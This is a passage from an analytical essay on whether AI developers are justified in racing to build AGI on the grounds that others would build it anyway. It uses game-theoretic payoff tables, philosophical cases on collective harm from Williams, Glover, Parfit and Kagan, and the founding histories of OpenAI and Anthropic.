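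A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt are the usual candidates. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give payoffs for both. In each pair of numbers below, the first is this developer's payoff and the second its rival's. Only the order of the payoffs is meant seriously. This is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
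| Developer races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival stops and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had stopped. A developer with these payoffs would welcome others stopping but would keep racing itself. If its executives sincerely promise to stop once everyone else does, they don't have these payoffs.

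In the stag hunt, mutual restraint is the best outcome for each:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Developer races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, the developer would hold back if it trusted the rival to do the same. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability q, its expected payoff is 5q from holding back and 3q + (1 − q) from racing, so with these numbers it should hold back when q is above one third. But mutual racing is also an equilibrium. If each side is convinced the other will race, both will race, and each can cite the other's conduct as proof that it was right.

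A developer that would stop if others did therefore has good reason to say so publicly and help set up inspections, because its rivals may need only reassurance to stop too. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections help only if breaking an agreement carries a penalty. In the first table, a penalty of 1.5 for racing would be enough to turn the game into a stag hunt, because it would lower the payoff from racing alone to 2.5 and from mutual racing to 0.5.

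People disagree about which table fits AI. In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) classifies AI development as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. He draws on older work showing that cooperation gets harder as the group grows, because each player's restraint achieves less while the temptation to defect stays the same. Players may also have different payoffs. Musk apparently prefers the race to a joint halt, while someone who thinks the race has a good chance of killing everyone would probably prefer the halt.

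### The case against racing and the reply to it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI is, or could become, a stag hunt. They oppose the view that a state, usually the United States, should race to AGI out of self-interest. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma above and change its numbers in three steps.

They first lower the payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 1, because they think a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit. The dangers go beyond misaligned AI. For example, a state might attack a rival that was close to AGI, or a small group might use an obedient AGI to seize power. A race leaves less time to make laws and treaties against such dangers. Racing also undermines technical safety work. Much of that work is testing whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer that would fall too far behind if it stopped. If progress is twice as fast, researchers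 have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next replaces it.

The second step lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. Supporters of racing expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the lead required may be much bigger than anyone can get. A state slightly behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it. The winner might also lose control of its own AI, in which case nobody would have the advantage.

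They then raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. They argue that states could cooperate on safety research, verify each other's compliance and punish cheating, which would bring benefits beyond avoiding the race. This third step is the least secure, because they do not estimate how likely such cooperation is and admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing it. Without it, racing alone and mutual restraint would both have a payoff of 3, so a state whose rival held back would do equally well by racing or holding back.

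Supporters of racing have a strong reply, which the paper sets out. If the rival is racing, most of the danger exists either way, so joining adds only a little risk and makes the rival much less likely to dominate. This is the small-difference version of the argument with an added benefit. The final payoffs support it, since if the rival races, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure about that ranking, because human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

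Their answer is that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. A state that races gives its rival a reason to fear losing and to give up on mutual restraint. How much influence a developer needs over its rival for this answer to work depends on the game. Suppose the rival will definitely race if the developer does. In the stag hunt, racing then gives the developer a payoff of 1, and holding back has a higher expected payoff if it reduces the rival's chance of racing to below 80%. In the original prisoner's dilemma, the chance would have to fall below one third. The exact figures depend on payoffs that nobody has measured, but restraint clearly needs much less influence on the rival in a stag hunt.

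Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more ambitious argument for racing in 2024. He argued that a healthy lead would let the United States use some of it for safety work at the critical moment and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. This resembles the safer-competitor version, with a country in place of a company. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that it requires China to let itself be overtaken without starting a war, and the American government to care about safety once it is ahead. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration.

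The two papers make a stronger case about China than about companies. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum denied that a race to AGI was under way, pointing to modest government investment, the movement of staff between laboratories and countries, and the many leading models that anyone could download. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought it far from clear that China was racing. They noted that the US government had allowed the sale of some advanced chips to China, which would be odd if the two countries were racing for world domination. None of this shows that if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google slowed down, the other two would do the same. Staff, for example, can move freely between companies that are racing hard for customers.

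### Rivals who reason alike

In the models so far, a developer's restraint could help only by influencing its rivals. A more unusual argument is that restraint may matter even without any influence. If two exact copies of the same person play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms with the same information, they will make the same choice. The only possible outcomes are mutual restraint, worth 3 to each, and mutual racing, worth 2, so each copy should hold back. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

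Applied to AI, the argument is that every developer can reason that "others would build it anyway." If several of them reach the same conclusion from the same premises, each should think of itself as choosing what all of them will do. It should then compare a world in which they all race with one in which none does, and the relative-contribution argument no longer supports joining.

Holding back can be better even if the copies are imperfect. Let m be the probability that the rival makes the same choice as the developer. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the expected payoff is 3m for holding back and 4(1 − m) + 2m for racing, so holding back is better when m is above 80%. In the stag hunt, it is better when m is above 43%.

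Many decision theorists reject this use of m because they think a choice should be judged by what it causes, and the developer's choice doesn't cause the rival's. The rival has either decided to race or it hasn't, and in a prisoner's dilemma racing gives the developer a higher payoff in both cases. Others reply that people who reason this way predictably end up with 2 when they could have had 3, and philosophers have not settled the dispute.

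For AI developers the practical objection is probably more serious, because real rivals are not much like copies. They disagree about how likely extinction is and how much the benefits of AI are worth. They also don't choose simultaneously and in isolation. A company can watch a competitor stop and still carry on, and the competitor's reasoning doesn't oblige it to stop too. The people most open to superrational arguments may also be the least likely to run a frontier developer, since some of them will have refused to join the race.

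Two companies that both justify racing by claiming to be the safest are using the same argument, and they might be similar enough for their choices to be linked even if a third company's choice is not. In the earlier example with three developers, one that drops out alone lowers total risk from 89.28% by 2.88 percentage points. If two drop out together, total risk falls by 17.28 points, six times as much, but the remaining developer still has a 72% chance of killing everyone.

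## Harms that many people cause together

If a developer adds almost nothing to total risk, whether that makes it acceptable to take part is a moral question. Since the 1970s, philosophers have explored such questions through invented cases, most of them about weapons, murder and torture.

### George and the keener chemist

The best-known case comes from Williams (1973), in *A critique of utilitarianism*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job strains the family because they have small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that George's refusal won't close the laboratory, and that the post will go to another chemist who has no such scruples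 and will pursue the research faster.

Utilitarians, who judge acts only by how much well-being they produce, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams doubted that this was the right answer, and he also objected to how easily utilitarians reach it. They hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so if George refuses the job, they would hold him responsible for what the other, more zealous chemist does in it. They also ask George to treat one of his deepest convictions as just another item to weigh. Williams thought that someone who set aside his convictions whenever doing so would produce more well-being would lose his integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and the convictions he lives by.

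George would reduce the total harm by accepting the job, so his case resembles the safer-competitor version, and Williams's argument could undermine that version. But the argument gives only George a reason to refuse. The keener chemist has no moral objection to the work, so it gives him no reason to refuse, and it gives little reason to founders who want advanced AI to exist as long as it is safe.

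The case also differs from a race between companies in two ways. George keeps the other man out just by accepting the laboratory's one post, whereas a new AI company adds a laboratory and may not displace anybody. George also does good by working slowly, but a careful developer that works slowly is unlikely to come first.

### Beans and percentage points

Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He judged acts by their consequences, so he couldn't simply say that some acts are wrong whatever they lead to.

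Sometimes people think an act is too small to matter only because they compare it with something enormous. A gift to charity leaves world hunger almost as bad as before, but it may save a life, which nobody would call trivial in another setting. Likewise, the 2.88 percentage points of risk that the third developer adds in the earlier example look minor next to the 86.4 points already there, but a company that created a 2.88% chance of extinction by itself would seem monstrous.

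Other harms are divided among so many people that each person's part is too small to notice. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village of a hundred people at lunchtime. Each takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but all the plates end up empty and each bandit still gets a hundred beans. Glover concludes that a contribution too small to notice counts as a fraction of the harm, not as zero. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

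Jonathan Glover's principle of divisibility counts each person's fraction of a shared harm. He doesn't apply it to elections, because they have a sharp threshold, and a vote that doesn't change who wins contributes nothing to the result. Extinction is also all or nothing, but several companies' contributions to the risk of it can add up. In Krueger's example, ten companies each add 1% to the risk, and none of them can treat its share as zero. The principle doesn't help when the harm would happen in full without any one contributor, because then there is no fraction to count.

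Glover answers the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway by pointing to side effects. A scientist who takes a weapons job gives up the chance to do useful work that the next applicant might not have looked for. He also makes weapons work a little more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, while refusing on principle can make it less respectable. If he takes the job in order to work slowly, he has to deceive people constantly, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. He would also look like a hypocrite if he campaigned against such research.

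Some side effects reinforce themselves. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls and even fewer people want to buy it. Glover calls this a spiral, and a race between AI developers is another example.

These side effects are one reason the net effect of participation differs from marginal risk. Glover admits that they won't always be decisive. An obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work might be right to accept the job. A frontier developer can hardly use that exception, since its rivals and investors watch it closely. But it can claim that its side effects are good, for example because competitors copy its safety measures. On Glover's reasoning, the safer-competitor version of the argument can therefore succeed if the facts support it.

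Glover had little sympathy for people who refuse to take part only to avoid doing wrong themselves. The Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn said that lies might come into the world, but not through him. Glover objected that other people may suffer as a result of such purity. He discussed another of Williams's cases, in which a foreigner arrives in a South American town as soldiers prepare to shoot twenty captives. They offer to free nineteen if he shoots one. Williams thought it far from obvious that the foreigner should accept. Glover thought that he should, although we might admire the character of someone who couldn't bring himself to do it.

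### Two gunmen and a thousand torturers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines two men who shoot a victim at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither man made any difference. If only the effects of single acts counted, neither would have done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit therefore claims that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. The people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here includes both gunmen but no bystanders.

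His most famous example has a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. At first, each torturer had one victim and turned a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but a thousand turns caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch on each of the thousand machines once. The victims suffer as much as before, although no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

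Parfit uses a principle about what a group does together to explain why these "harmless torturers" still act wrongly. Suppose people will suffer if enough members of a group act in a certain way, and will suffer most if all of them do. Under this principle, a member who knows this and believes that enough of the others will act that way does wrong by joining in.

Both cases show that the small-difference version fails. A developer that says its rivals would have killed everyone anyway is like a gunman who says the other gunman would have killed the victim anyway. The developer's excuse is its belief that others will carry on, but under Parfit's principle that belief is one of the conditions that make joining wrong.

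Parfit later changed his explanation. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, he wrote that we never need to appeal to what groups do together. On this view, each torturer acts wrongly because he adds a tiny but real amount of pain to each of a thousand people, and the total is the same as when he tortured one person severely. Glover's bean argument uses the same reasoning.

For overdetermined harms, the draft relies on what each person has reason to believe. When a victim will live only if both gunmen hold their fire, a gunman who holds fire can't make things worse, and he will save the victim if the other gunman does the same. Each should therefore hold fire if there is even the slightest chance that the other will. By this reasoning, a developer that thinks its rivals' work is lethal should stay out in the hope that they will stop, unless its own participation does some good,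 which a small-difference developer does not claim.

If there is no hope at all, Parfit asks why the men fired, since their motives may still deserve blame. A developer that was certain the race would kill everyone would struggle to explain its motives for joining, because it would have little time to use the money it made.

### The chance of being the one who matters

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan used probabilities to defend the focus on single acts. Suppose a shop orders another 25 chickens each time it has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on how many birds die, but one in every 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know whether he will trigger an order has an expected effect of 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, the same as if every purchase killed one bird.

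Parfit had used similar arithmetic for elections. If a vote has a one-in-100-million chance of deciding who governs 200 million people, its expected benefit is twice the average citizen's gain from having the better candidate win. He added that nuclear engineers can't ignore a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, especially if many components carry that risk every day. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths.

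Kagan thought that even the torturers' case must have a hidden threshold. If a victim reports mild pain before the first press and severe pain after the last, some press must change his report. Julia Nefsky replied, also in 2011, that a changed report doesn't prove that the press made the pain worse. The severity of pain may be too vague for any single press to increase it. If so, there is no decisive press whose probability we could multiply by the harm. She later argued that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens.

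This dispute matters less for extinction than for pain, because humanity either survives or doesn't. Kagan's method fits AI risk fairly well, but it doesn't make every developer's contribution equal. The chicken buyer's expected effect equals the average only because he doesn't know his place in the sequence. The third developer in the earlier example knows that someone else will probably build superintelligence anyway, so it adds only about a tenth of its average share. Under Kagan's argument, that contribution still isn't zero. The same arithmetic supports a careful developer joining the race if it is more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it.

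### Adding nothing and lowering the total

A developer that lowers total risk has a defense that the second gunman lacks, because some people may live thanks to what it does. In a similar case from Parfit, one man tricks a victim into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. A second man can save somebody else's life, but only by an act that will also kill the victim immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks the second man should do it. The victim loses nothing that matters, another person survives, and the poisoner is the real murderer.

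The second man would not have killed anyone if there had been no poisoner. A developer can compare itself to him only if it would have stayed out of the race had its rivals done so. Whether it would have stayed out is open to doubt when its leader, like Amodei, also wants AI for its benefits.

The poisoned man is also certain to die, whereas a rival's AI might turn out to be safe. In the LessWrong figures used earlier, the chance of doom is 15% if the careful company builds AGI first and 30% if a rival does. The table uses these figures and makes the generous assumption that the company's entry simply replaces the rival. It gives the chance of each combination of outcomes under two assumptions about how the two companies' failures are related.

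| Which system would be fatal | Failures are independent | The company fails only where the rival would too |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.5% | 70% |
| Only the rival's | 25.5% | 15% |
| Only the company's | 10.5% | 0% |
| Both | 4.5% | 15% |

Total risk falls from 30% to 15% in both columns. In the first, there is a 10.5% chance that the company kills everyone when the rival would have killed nobody. In the second, the company never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, much like the man in Parfit's case. This difference doesn't matter to someone who counts only results. But many people think killing is worse than failing to save, and they may want more than a lower total risk before they approve of the first column.

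### A rule against building doomsday machines

In a 2025 exchange about Anthropic on LessWrong, Ben Pace, who helps run the forum, argued that racing would not be justified even if it lowered the total harm. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. He argued that some plan similar to Anthropic's could do good on balance, though he didn't claim that Anthropic itself was doing so.

Both men thought consequences matter most in the end. But Pace argued that people are bad at predicting them, so they do better to treat some acts as forbidden even when those acts seem to have better consequences. Suppose an assassin is going to kill two people but will spare one if you kill the other. Pace thought you would still be wrong to kill, and that the courts should punish you for murder. He considered "don't build a doomsday machine" an equally simple rule, and building one a far greater sin than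 murder. He did not think that others building one made it acceptable. If several people are planning to murder Bob, you still may not try to murder him yourself, even in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed.

The assassin's offer is nearly the same as the soldiers' offer to the foreigner, but with two victims instead of twenty. Glover would presumably tell you to accept it, so the example won't convince anyone who already agrees with him. The example of Bob is more persuasive, partly because you could warn him or call the police. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to ask governments to stop all developers, including itself.

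Nanda replied that ordinary morality has exceptions. He thought it was right for Allied soldiers to kill Nazi soldiers, and he didn't want countries to give up their nuclear weapons while others kept theirs. Refraining from murder saves the victim, but if a company refrains from building AGI, somebody else may build it and everyone may die anyway. He agreed that a company would be highly reckless to continue if it were the only one that could cause extinction, since stopping would bring the risk to zero. But he thought that if a disaster may well happen anyway, a developer can be justified in creating some new risk to reduce the total, as long as it has allowed for its own bias and overconfidence.

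He also pointed out that Pace had defended rules by their results, so they still had to decide which rule would have the best results. Pace accepted that rules have exceptions, but denied that other people's wrongdoing was one. Pace said that a general who calls war inevitable never has to take responsibility for starting it.

A serious weakness of Nanda's exception is that each developer decides for itself whether it qualifies. A company that overestimates its safety will probably also overestimate how well it has corrected for this error. A rule that allows only the safest developer to build AI would therefore restrain reckless companies only if they knew they were reckless.

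Pace's rule has the opposite weakness, because the most careful developers are the most likely to obey it, and they would leave the race to the others. Glover made a similar objection to asking "what if everyone did that?" A country that disarms because universal disarmament would be best may be destroyed if no other country disarms.

How much this matters depends on what happens when a careful developer leaves. Nanda expected the other laboratories to carry on much as before. Pace thought that a company closing a business worth billions for fear of causing extinction would shock the public and rivals' employees into taking the danger more seriously. If an outside judge could determine which developers were safer, Nanda's exception would be harder to abuse.

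### Risk imposed without consent

Nanda made the earlier comparison with surgeons, and Pace objected that patients have to consent. The existence of rivals doesn't answer that objection. If one factory releases toxic smoke over a town without asking, that doesn't mean the townspeople have agreed to smoke from a second. The small-difference version is especially weak here, because people would bear an extra risk and get no protection in return.

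A developer that lowers total risk has a better case because the people who bear the risk also gain from the reduction, whereas in Pace's assassin example one person dies so that another can live. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency because almost anyone would agree if asked. Nearly everyone would likewise choose the lower risk if the only options were those in the LessWrong example, a 30% risk without the careful company or 26.25% with it.

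People might prefer that nobody build the technology, and they aren't unconscious, so they can be asked. When others also impose the risk, imposing a smaller one can be the best choice for a company acting alone, but that doesn't allow the company to assume that the public agrees.

Pace described two plans that might be "only morally murky". In one, a company loudly announces that it is building a potential doomsday machine and that the public should shut down its whole industry. It lobbies seriously for the shutdown, and tries to make the technology safer only because nobody has stopped it. In the other, a company never develops or releases frontier capabilities, its employees promise not to do so elsewhere, and it uses its position to warn the public about the danger.

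Another participant compared the loud announcement to asking for consent. Nanda thought consent was a reasonable standard, though he doubted that governments' decisions reflect what informed people want. Pace wanted more than consent. He mainly argued that people shouldn't trust their own calculations when they are about to cross a moral line.

Warning people about a danger doesn't mean they have consented to it, even if they stay silent afterward. A company that asks governments to stop the race and is refused has a better claim to public permission than one that never asked, but no single government can consent on behalf of everyone who might die.

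Nanda compared the problem to the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments vaccinated people in ways that may have made resistant strains more likely. He noted that nobody had elected the vaccine manufacturers either. But they were carrying out policies that governments, many of them elected, had chosen and could reverse. AI developers would have comparable permission only if governments had considered the risk of extinction and decided to let them continue.

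## The founding of OpenAI and of Anthropic

In Williams's example, George could slow down a weapons laboratory by taking its one vacant post. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic instead created new laboratories, arguing that others would build AGI anyway and might do it worse. Their emails and founding documents show how they used the safer-competitor version of the argument when they could still have stayed out of the race.

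### An email about Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation", and they announced OpenAI that December. Altman's email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and appears in *OpenAI email archives*, a LessWrong post that compiles the court filings.

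Altman's email gave no reason to think Google more dangerous than a newcomer. Musk later offered one, telling Tucker Carlson that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, was not taking AI safety seriously enough. The founders also feared that whoever controlled AGI could rule the world. In 2017, two of them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", which Musk thought Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind might create. That danger is different from extinction, and a company could be less likely than its rivals to set up a dictatorship but no better at keeping its AI under control.

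A commenter on the archive suspected that Musk would have found a reason to build AGI himself whatever Page had said. The commenter argued that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it better than anyone else, so they rarely explore joining someone else's project to improve it. The safer-competitor version is easily misused to justify what someone already wanted to do, because it compares entering the race only with staying out. Someone worried about Google's carelessness could also have tried to make Google more careful.

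DeepMind reacted to OpenAI almost immediately, if Altman's information was right. He told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to "try to kill it", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. OpenAI soon began to act like a competitor too. In February 2016 Musk urged colleagues to work with "a high sense of urgency" because DeepMind's chances were rising every year. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that to build safe AGI, OpenAI needed the best results in the field each year, more than eight times as many specialised AI training chips, and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". OpenAI (2024) published both emails while fighting Musk in court. Sutskever's requirements follow from the founding argument, since a company that hopes to do good by coming first has to try to win.

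### A promise to stop and assist

OpenAI first published its Charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). In it, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

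This promise fits the safer-competitor version well. If the goal is for a careful developer to come first, it shouldn't matter whether that developer is OpenAI. Keeping the promise would also take a competitor out of the race, much as merging teams would, which Armstrong and colleagues recommended.

But the Charter names no outside judge of whether a rival is safety-conscious. A company that entered the race because it thought itself more careful than others will not easily conclude that a rival qualifies. The promise to stop competing also covers only a rival that is ahead. If two companies both expect to succeed within two years, each can deny that it should be the one to stop. Until the promise takes effect, the Charter gives OpenAI reason to race, because it also commits the company to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities".

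In 2019, when Microsoft was about to invest in OpenAI, Dario Amodei, then one of OpenAI's senior researchers, put preserving the promise at the top of a list of safety demands. Altman agreed, according to a *New Yorker* report quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, but as the deal was closing Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. He also said that Altman denied the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, but Altman doesn't remember this. Amodei now runs a competing company, so his account needs some caution. A veto over mergers would have made it harder for OpenAI to assist a rival, but OpenAI could still have stopped competing with it.

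OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger in November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever testified Anthropic at first expressed "excitement". The deal might have put Amodei in charge of both, but Altman returned within days and the companies remained rivals.

The Charter regained some force in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the new company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, according to Delaware News (2025). The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the reorganisation,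 welcomed this in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) as a renewed promise to stop and assist, but added that the promise would bind the company legally only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it isn't.

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, left the promise out, but he didn't withdraw the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website two months later. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, therefore went too far in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman also expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but this joint work would not require OpenAI to give up its place in the race. Tech Brew, summarising the *New Yorker* report, says insiders no longer think the Charter guides the company's behaviour.

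OpenAI's view of competition has also changed. In 2018 it treated a competitive race as a danger. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power, though they also proposed shared safety standards.

### Why Anthropic wanted frontier models

Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic with other former colleagues in 2021. Members of the founding team had already advanced the technology considerably by working out scaling laws, which describe how AI improves predictably with more computing power and data, and by leading the training of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

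Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the company's main reason for existing, which is that safety researchers need frontier models. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also have to see how those methods change as models grow. Anthropic expected that if advanced AI is very dangerous, only experiments on large models could prove it. Buying access to another company's model would not be enough, because much of this work involves retraining a model or examining its internal workings.

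The argument about frontier models could justify Anthropic's entry even if it never led the race, because the argument concerns s, the term in the earlier break-even formula for the risk a company removes by means other than coming first. But researchers could also study frontier models inside existing developers, as Anthropic's founders had done. Anthropic answered that the work needed an institution that both had large models and put safety first. This answer is persuasive only if OpenAI was no longer such an institution.

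Anthropic acknowledged that safety research of this kind could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. If alignment proved practically impossible, it planned to collect the evidence, raise the alarm and help make the case for halting development. Anthropic warned that this evidence might come suddenly, since models could look safe until they were very powerful.

Amodei's "race to the top" adds a second contribution to s, the safety work that Anthropic gets its rivals to do. In 2023 Anthropic argued that other developers might invest more in alignment research if it made models more valuable to customers, and gave the example of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Some people dispute whether developing this method counted as safety research, because it also made models more profitable. The example shows a limit of the race to the top, because competition spreads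 precautions that pay for themselves, but a rival has little commercial reason to copy a six-month delay for testing, which costs money.

The forum commenter kouteiheika quotes a passage, attributed to Anthropic, that calls the company's position "a calculated bet". According to the passage, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. This claim is more ambitious than the one about research because it concerns who leads. According to Zvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still maintained in January 2026 that others would go ahead regardless.

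### Near the front or at it

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and started a chatbot boom, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the boom by little more than half a year at most. This supports the premise that others would proceed, although OpenAI had itself entered the race to make it safer.

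Anthropic said it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. In a 2023 discussion, *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, a commenter recalled that the first limited release came about two months after the bankruptcy of Anthropic's largest funder, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and a month before Google's $300 million investment. Anthropic may have acted both because the gap had narrowed and because it needed money, and the timing alone can't show how much each reason mattered.

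Some supporters believed that Anthropic would stay slightly behind its competitors. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* reported that an employee had described Anthropic's aim as staying near the front to keep its research relevant, but not in the lead, so as not to accelerate the race. Amodei had also said in an interview that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build much bigger models than other companies. He wanted it to do safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art".

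In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version outperformed GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, on most common tests. Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise not to push the frontier. The public evidence for such a promise is weak. The employee's remark is second-hand, Amodei was describing how he thought a company should behave, and the 2023 statement of Anthropic's views contains no commitment to stay behind. There is stronger evidence that people at Anthropic encouraged others to expect that it wouldn't push the frontier. Someone who joined or funded the company because of that expectation would have reason to feel misled, even without a formal promise.

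Defenders could reply that GPT-4 was a year old by then and that OpenAI probably had something better in private. The LessWrong commenter had considered the same defence of the first Claude, that it might have been ahead of public models but not unreleased ones. But a model can drive the race without being the most advanced in existence, because customers and investors respond to what they can see, and rivals have to respond to them.

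By 2026 the two companies were competing openly for the lead. After Anthropic announced a more powerful model called Mythos in April, OpenAI told investors that having more computing power gave it an advantage over Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026).

### Whether the newcomers sped up the race

The founding of OpenAI led to Anthropic, to xAI, which Musk started in 2023, and to Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever later left OpenAI to start. Anthropic's founders applied OpenAI's reasoning to OpenAI itself. Musk's and Sutskever's motives are less clear, but anyone who trusts their own judgement more than that of the companies already racing can easily repeat the argument. It had come up inside OpenAI in 2017, when Brockman and Sutskever refused Musk control because he might become the dictator they had set out to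 prevent. In the Armstrong model, each additional team usually makes the others less careful. Some of these people might have founded AI companies without OpenAI, but they would have lacked the experience and reputation they gained there.

ChatGPT provides the best evidence that a newcomer accelerated a rival. Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it to the general public. Within about three months of ChatGPT's launch, Google announced a public competitor. Amodei later said that Anthropic had not caused this acceleration, and that Google's reaction might have mattered ten times more than anything else. He added that Anthropic then did a lot to stay on the frontier. OpenAI's founders had wanted to beat Google to AGI, and their product pushed Google to move faster. The sequence of events is well documented, but nobody knows when Google would have released a chatbot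 without ChatGPT.

New companies can also bring more money into the field. The Information reports that OpenAI asked investors in a $6.6 billion funding round not to back Anthropic, xAI or Safe Superintelligence. Many investors were funding several AI companies to hedge, and one large investor in OpenAI said the request alone would not stop them from doing so. A newcomer increases total spending if investors back it with additional money instead of splitting the same sum between two companies. The report doesn't show how often investors add money in this way.

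Anthropic's strongest claim to have improved its rivals' conduct is that it led them to adopt written safety policies. It published a policy in September 2023 that tied further development to safety measures. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind the next May. Neel Nanda, who didn't defend Anthropic's actions as a whole, credited it with helping to establish such policies. The timing fits that view, but the British government was also asking developers for safety policies in 2023, so rivals might have written them anyway. Publishing a similar policy is also weaker evidence of greater care than delaying a profitable model would be.

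The record on legislation is also mixed. Supporters hope a frontier company can use its standing to push for good laws. In 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, criticised a New York AI safety bill, partly because he thought smaller companies might face multi-million-dollar fines for minor violations. The bill's author answered that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on computing for a frontier model's final training run. Clark preferred a single national rule, which is reasonable, but the episode shows that a careful company's political influence can also work against safety rules.

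Estimates of what would have happened without these companies are guesses. In the LessWrong exchange about Anthropic, one participant, who had given up advancing AI capabilities about ten years earlier, found it very hard to estimate how much difference that decision had made. A commenter replied that AGI might arrive five to ten years later if OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all stopped. The commenter believed that most other developers were following these three or pursuing dead ends. For example, many researchers had been considering ways to train models to reason at length, but the industry invested heavily in the idea only after OpenAI released o1, a model that showed it worked.

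Even if the estimate is right, each company isn't necessarily responsible for a third of the lost time. If one stopped and the other two carried on at full speed, the delay might be a few months. The estimate also becomes less plausible as other developers learn from the leaders, because they would need less time to catch up.

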